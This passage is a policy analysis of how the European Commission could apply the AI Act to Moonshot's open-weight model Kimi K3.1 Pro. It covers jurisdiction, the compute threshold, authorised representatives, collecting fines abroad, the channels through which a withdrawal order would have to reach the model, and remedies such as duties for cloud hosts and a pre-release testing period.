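Under Article 2, Moonshot has duties for the model only if it placed the model on the EU market. Prighter says the Act also applies to any company whose AI system produces output used in the EU, but that rule does not cover models. A paid service and a download page, both open to Europeans, would be good evidence that Moonshot had placed the model on the EU market.

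Moonshot could have avoided this by excluding the EU from its licence. The Chinese company Tencent has done so in the licences for several of its Hunyuan models, which do not apply in the EU, Britain or South Korea. Moonshot could add such a clause to its next model's licence, but this would not undo the release of K3.1 Pro.

The Commission would also need to establish that the model has systemic risk. K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters but uses only about 104 billion of them for each token (问舟, 2026, *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*). Only the active parameters count towards the compute estimate. Moonshot trained its 2025 model, K2, on 15.5 trillion tokens. If it trained K3.1 Pro on the same number, the main training run took about 6 × (1.04 × 10^11) × (1.55 × 10^13) = 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, just below the threshold of 10^25. But K3.1 Pro was probably trained on more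 text, and Moonshot reports using substantially more compute than before in the later stages of training. K3.1 Pro is therefore likely to be over the threshold, and the Commission could designate it even if it were not.

Testing this model would be easier than the rest of the enforcement process. The Commission normally needs the provider's cooperation to examine a model, but its experts could download this one and run it on their own machines.

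### The representative and the open-source exemption

Article 54 would normally have required Moonshot to appoint an authorised representative before the release. Friedl (2025) calls such a duty a "cornerstone" of EU digital and product-safety law, and points to similar rules for data protection, online platforms and medical devices. The representative must check that the provider has prepared its technical documentation, keep a copy for ten years and answer the AI Office's requests. Steptoe's *Obligations for Authorized Representatives of General-Purpose AI models* (2024) explains that officials can address the representative in addition to the provider or instead of the provider. If the representative has reason to think that the provider is breaking the rules, it must resign and tell the AI Office why.

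Providers of free and open-source models do not need a representative, unless the model has systemic risk. Moonshot would probably not qualify for this exemption even without the systemic-risk exception. The K3 licence, quoted in Willison (2026), requires a company that sells access to models and has more than $20 million in annual revenue to make a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially. The Commission does not accept licences with such conditions as open source, and Moonshot itself calls K3 "open weight". K3.1 Pro has its own licence, so this reasoning applies to it only if Moonshot kept the clause.

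If Moonshot has not appointed a representative, it is in breach of Article 54, and the Commission can ask it to appoint one and fine it for refusing. Mätzler reports that the AI Office's first requests for information show that the Office expects providers to have a representative by now. But lacking one does not automatically take the model off the market or prevent the Commission from acting against Moonshot directly. In a 1973 case against the American company Continental Can, the EU's top court held that a decision is properly notified once it has reached the company and the company can read it.

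Getting documents from China could be harder. China's Data Security Law forbids companies from giving data stored in China to foreign law-enforcement bodies without official approval. Moonshot could cite that law if the Commission asked for its test records, and a representative in Europe would have only the copies Moonshot had sent.

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, contains a similar duty but applies it by size. A foreign AI company with no address in the country must appoint a domestic representative if it meets any of these conditions:

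- total revenue of at least 1 trillion won (about $700 million) in the previous year
- revenue from AI services of at least 10 billion won (about $7 million) in the previous year
- an average of at least 1 million daily users in South Korea over the last three months of the previous year

South Korea can fine a foreign developer up to 30 million won, or about $20,000, for failing to appoint a local representative, but the government has promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. The fine is too small to persuade a large company by itself. The duty could still work, because a representative costs little and a company that wants Korean customers has few reasons to refuse. The EU has no size threshold and can fine a provider at least 500 times as much, but it exempts some open-source developers that South Korea would cover.

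### Collecting a fine

Neither duty guarantees that anyone will pay a fine. Article 101 of the AI Act lets the Commission fine the provider of a general-purpose AI model, but not collect the fine from the provider's representative. The Digital Services Act (DSA), by contrast, lets authorities hold a platform's legal representative liable.

Within the EU, a Commission fine is directly enforceable. Once a national authority has checked that the decision is genuine, local officials can seize the company's property or bank balance. They may also be able to intercept money that others owe it. For example, if Moonshot sells subscriptions through an app store run by an Irish company, an Irish court might order the store to pay the Commission before it pays Moonshot. Moonshot could respond by ending those sales, which would leave little to seize.

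To collect a fine outside the EU, the Commission would need a foreign court's help. Courts routinely enforce foreign judgments over unpaid bills, but they have traditionally refused to enforce another state's penalties for breaking its public law. The US Supreme Court stated the rule in 1825: "The Courts of no country execute the penal laws of another". Singapore inherited a similar rule from English law. The 2019 Hague convention on foreign judgments would not help, because it excludes administrative matters. Chinese courts can also refuse to enforce foreign judgments they consider contrary to China's sovereignty or public interest.

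Without this rule, a European company could have its assets seized at home for breaking a foreign censorship law. But the rule also leaves regulators with little power over companies that keep no money in their territory. The American company Clearview AI, which built a face-recognition database from photographs on the internet, has no office in the EU. France's data-protection authority fined Clearview €20 million in 2022 and added €5.2 million in 2023 because the company had not shown that it was complying. The Dutch authority fined Clearview €30.5 million in 2024 and said it was looking into whether it could hold the company's directors personally responsible.

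An unpaid fine could still make it harder for Moonshot to open a European office or win large European customers. That gives Moonshot a reason to comply only if it values those things more than keeping the model available.

### Where the order would reach

The order would have to follow the model through several channels.

Moonshot's own website, apps and API are the easiest to restrict, because Moonshot can close them to Europeans itself. If it refused, the Commission could treat the Kimi chatbot as an AI system. According to Christoph, the 2026 amendments to the AI Act were to give the AI Office sole supervision of AI systems whose developer also made the underlying model. If an authority has no other effective way to end a serious risk, the EU's 2019 market surveillance regulation lets it order content removed from a website and then require internet companies to restrict access to the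 site. The regulation's drafters had in mind websites that sell products, so Moonshot could argue that it does not cover a website that is itself the product.

Cloud hosts are a larger gap. By late July, seven providers were offering K3 through the marketplace OpenRouter, according to Willison. Databricks offers Kimi models to its business customers as part of its own service. Many hosts have offices or customers in the EU, so authorities can find them easily. But Article 93 applies only to the model's provider, and the Act's duties for importers and distributors cover only AI systems. If Moonshot cooperated, it could use its agreements with the large hosts to require them to stop offering the model. If it did not, the Commission would have to persuade the hosts to stop, or argue that a company offering the model as its own product had itself become a provider.

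Hugging Face, which has an office in Paris, stores Moonshot's model weights and is a hosting service under the DSA. An authority could notify it that the files were illegal in the EU. Apple and Google refused to act on a similar notice about DeepSeek from Berlin's data-protection commissioner, but a formal Commission decision against the model would be stronger evidence of illegality. A host that knowingly leaves illegal content up can lose its protection from liability. Hugging Face might therefore block European downloads, though people could still get the files from a Chinese site or from each other.

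The model's size limits how far copies can spread. At 16 bits per parameter, the weights take up 5.6 terabytes. Compressing them to 4 bits reduces this to 1.4 terabytes, which a fast office connection of one gigabit per second could download in about three hours. Running the model is harder, because even the compressed version would need about ten Nvidia H200 chips, with 141 gigabytes of memory each, just to hold the weights. Most people will therefore use the model through a company with a data centre, which authorities can find more easily than a laptop.

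A recall is hardest to carry out when companies already run the weights on their own servers, because Moonshot has no list of these companies and cannot switch off their copies. National authorities can act against a particular AI system that presents a risk, and a banking supervisor could tell a bank to stop using the model, but each would first have to know where it was running. Hodge (2026) reports in *Fears grow over companies’ use of cheaper, potentially dangerous Chinese AI* that regulators worry about companies relying on Chinese models without realising it, because "open-source" software they use may contain one.

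| Channel | Who could end access | Legal route in the EU | What could remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot's own service | Moonshot, app stores, internet providers | AI Act, then the 2019 market-surveillance regulation | Access through a VPN |
| Cloud hosts | The host | None aimed at hosts of models | Hosts outside the EU |
| Hugging Face | Hugging Face | Notice under the DSA | Other download sites |
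| Companies running the weights | Each company | National powers over AI systems, sector regulators | Copies nobody has reported |
| Modified copies | Whoever supplies them | AI Act, if the supplier counts as a provider or sells an AI system | Private copies and models trained on Kimi's answers |

Modified copies also make it hard to decide what counts as the same model. K3.1 Pro is K3 with more training, so an order that named only K3.1 Pro would leave the closely related K3 available. Other companies also build on Moonshot's work. Fortune (2026) reports that the coding company Cursor used Kimi to help build its agent Composer 2, and that the start-up Thinking Machines used Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data for a model called Inkling. A Composer-style product built on K3.1 Pro might fall under the order if it contained Moonshot's weights. A model trained on Kimi's answers but containing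 none of those weights would probably fall outside it. Almost no company that modifies the weights will use enough compute to become a provider itself.

The American experience suggests that removal would be slow even with the government's support. In November 2026, the Republican chairs of two US House committees warned that taking Chinese open-weight models out of American companies would take years, The Record reported. They cited Cursor and the delivery company DoorDash as examples. They recommended barring the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. This is more realistic than a general recall because the government can set conditions for its contractors and inspect them.

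Warnings may achieve more than an order. According to The Decoder, the policy analyst Dean Ball expects the US government to avoid a ban and instead create enough legal uncertainty to deter regulated companies, for example through a Federal Reserve warning about possible hidden backdoors. He thinks the warning would not even need to be well founded. That makes this method dangerous, because a developer that loses business over a vague official warning has no decision to challenge. The AI Act would at least give Moonshot reasons and a hearing.

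### Large American companies

By contrast, a company like OpenAI or Google has European offices, customers and income, so the Commission can deliver a decision to it and collect a fine. It also has much more to lose by leaving. In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company might cease operating in the EU if it could not comply with the draft AI Act. Within days he said it had no plans to leave.

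Companies more often hold back a product than leave the market. Meta announced in July 2024 that it would not release its next multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, in the EU, and blamed an unpredictable regulatory environment. Apple delayed its Apple Intelligence features on European iPhones until 2025, citing the EU's competition rules for large platforms. A delay costs a company less than leaving and still puts pressure on officials, because European users can see what they are missing. It also gives competitors a chance to win those users. Holding back a product would not help a company resist a withdrawal order, because the Commission would also want the product off the market.

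In *The Brussels Effect* (2020), the legal scholar Anu Bradford argues that companies instead adopt EU rules everywhere when the EU market is too valuable to abandon and making a separate product for it is impractical or too costly. In *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Charlotte Siegmann and Markus Anderljung expected this to hold for parts of the AI Act. The record under data-protection law is mixed. In 2018 Microsoft extended the main rights in the new European law to its customers worldwide, while Facebook moved about 1.5 billion users outside Europe from its Irish terms of service to its American ones.

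The theory suggests that testing duties will have more effect abroad than withdrawal orders. A developer trains and evaluates a model once, so tests done to meet EU rules also cover the version it sells in Brazil. But access is easy to divide by country, so a company can withdraw a model in the EU and go on selling it elsewhere, as Meta's licences showed.

The US government can also press the EU on a company's behalf. In September 2025, Reuters reported that the Commission had held back a fine against Google over its advertising business because of concerns about US tariffs. The Commission imposed the €2.95 billion fine a few days later, and President Trump threatened a trade investigation. That December, after the EU fined X, the US trade representative named European companies, including SAP and Mistral AI, that could face restrictions in return. The State Department also barred the former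 commissioner Thierry Breton, a leading figure behind the EU's digital rules, from the United States.

This pressure can affect timing, but it has not stopped enforcement. In the last week of July 2026, the EU imposed billions of euros in fines on large technology companies, according to *EU unveils global AI watchdog team as landmark AI Act takes effect* (2026). Ordering the withdrawal of a leading American model would be a harder decision than any of those fines, because it would invite retaliation and cut off the European businesses that depend on the model. The Commission would therefore have good reason to try restricting the model first.

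### Proposed remedies

Closing the gap for cloud hosts would help most with a model as large as K3.1 Pro. Before a host offers a model with systemic risk, the EU could require it to check that the developer has notified the Commission and appointed a representative. The host would also have to stop serving the model in the EU after a withdrawal. Product-safety law already requires online marketplaces to collect details of their sellers. The duty should apply only to models above the compute threshold or designated by the Commission, because Hugging Face stores too many models for it to check each one. Small hosts might object to the cost, but checking a short official list would cost little. The main weakness is that hosts outside the EU could keep serving a withdrawn model, and smaller models can run without a host.

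Mutual recognition would let one country's authority rely on another's tests, which would save work, especially where the AI Office is short of testers. Christoph points to an international network, whose members include the EU, the United States, Britain, Japan and South Korea, that is developing shared approaches to evaluation. But governments that agree on a test may still respond differently to its results. After the same hacking result, one may restrict a model while another gives it to its own security agencies. Brussels would also learn little from Moonshot's Chinese filing, because China's standard does not test for hacking.

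Cooperation between authorities could work where a foreign fine cannot, because the home government has direct power over the developer. Stan (2026), in *China is investigating the AI labs Anthropic named*, reports that China's internet regulator is already investigating Moonshot and DeepSeek over data that may have reached Anthropic. The investigation shows that the regulator can act against Moonshot, but it is acting for China's own reasons and might not do the same for Europe. Plans for wider cooperation are at an early stage. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the EU has backed an initiative by Finland and Norway, signed by 20 other countries, for an international body to monitor AI safety. The US government opposes international regulation. In November, Uuk summarised a Financial Times report that the EU hoped the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections would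 make a global agreement more likely.

None of these measures can retrieve weights that people have already copied, so the case is strongest for checking a model before its developer publishes the weights. Moonshot offered K3.1 Pro as a hosted service for 12 days before releasing the weights, and could still have changed the model or cancelled the release during that time. A rule could turn that interval into a fixed testing period of, say, 20 business days, with a power to delay publication if the results were bad. Testers would need to examine the weights as well as the service, since downloaded copies can lose their safeguards.

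Such a rule would slow down researchers and small companies that depend on open models, and the tests would still miss some dangers. It should therefore cover only the most capable models, and an authority that wanted a longer delay should have to give reasons by a deadline. The EU could impose it on Moonshot as a condition of entering the European market, but Moonshot could exclude Europe and publish the weights anyway, and copies would reach Europe within hours. Only a rule in China, or an agreement that China joined, could stop the publication. China's current rules do not clearly require a developer to file before it releases a model's weights.
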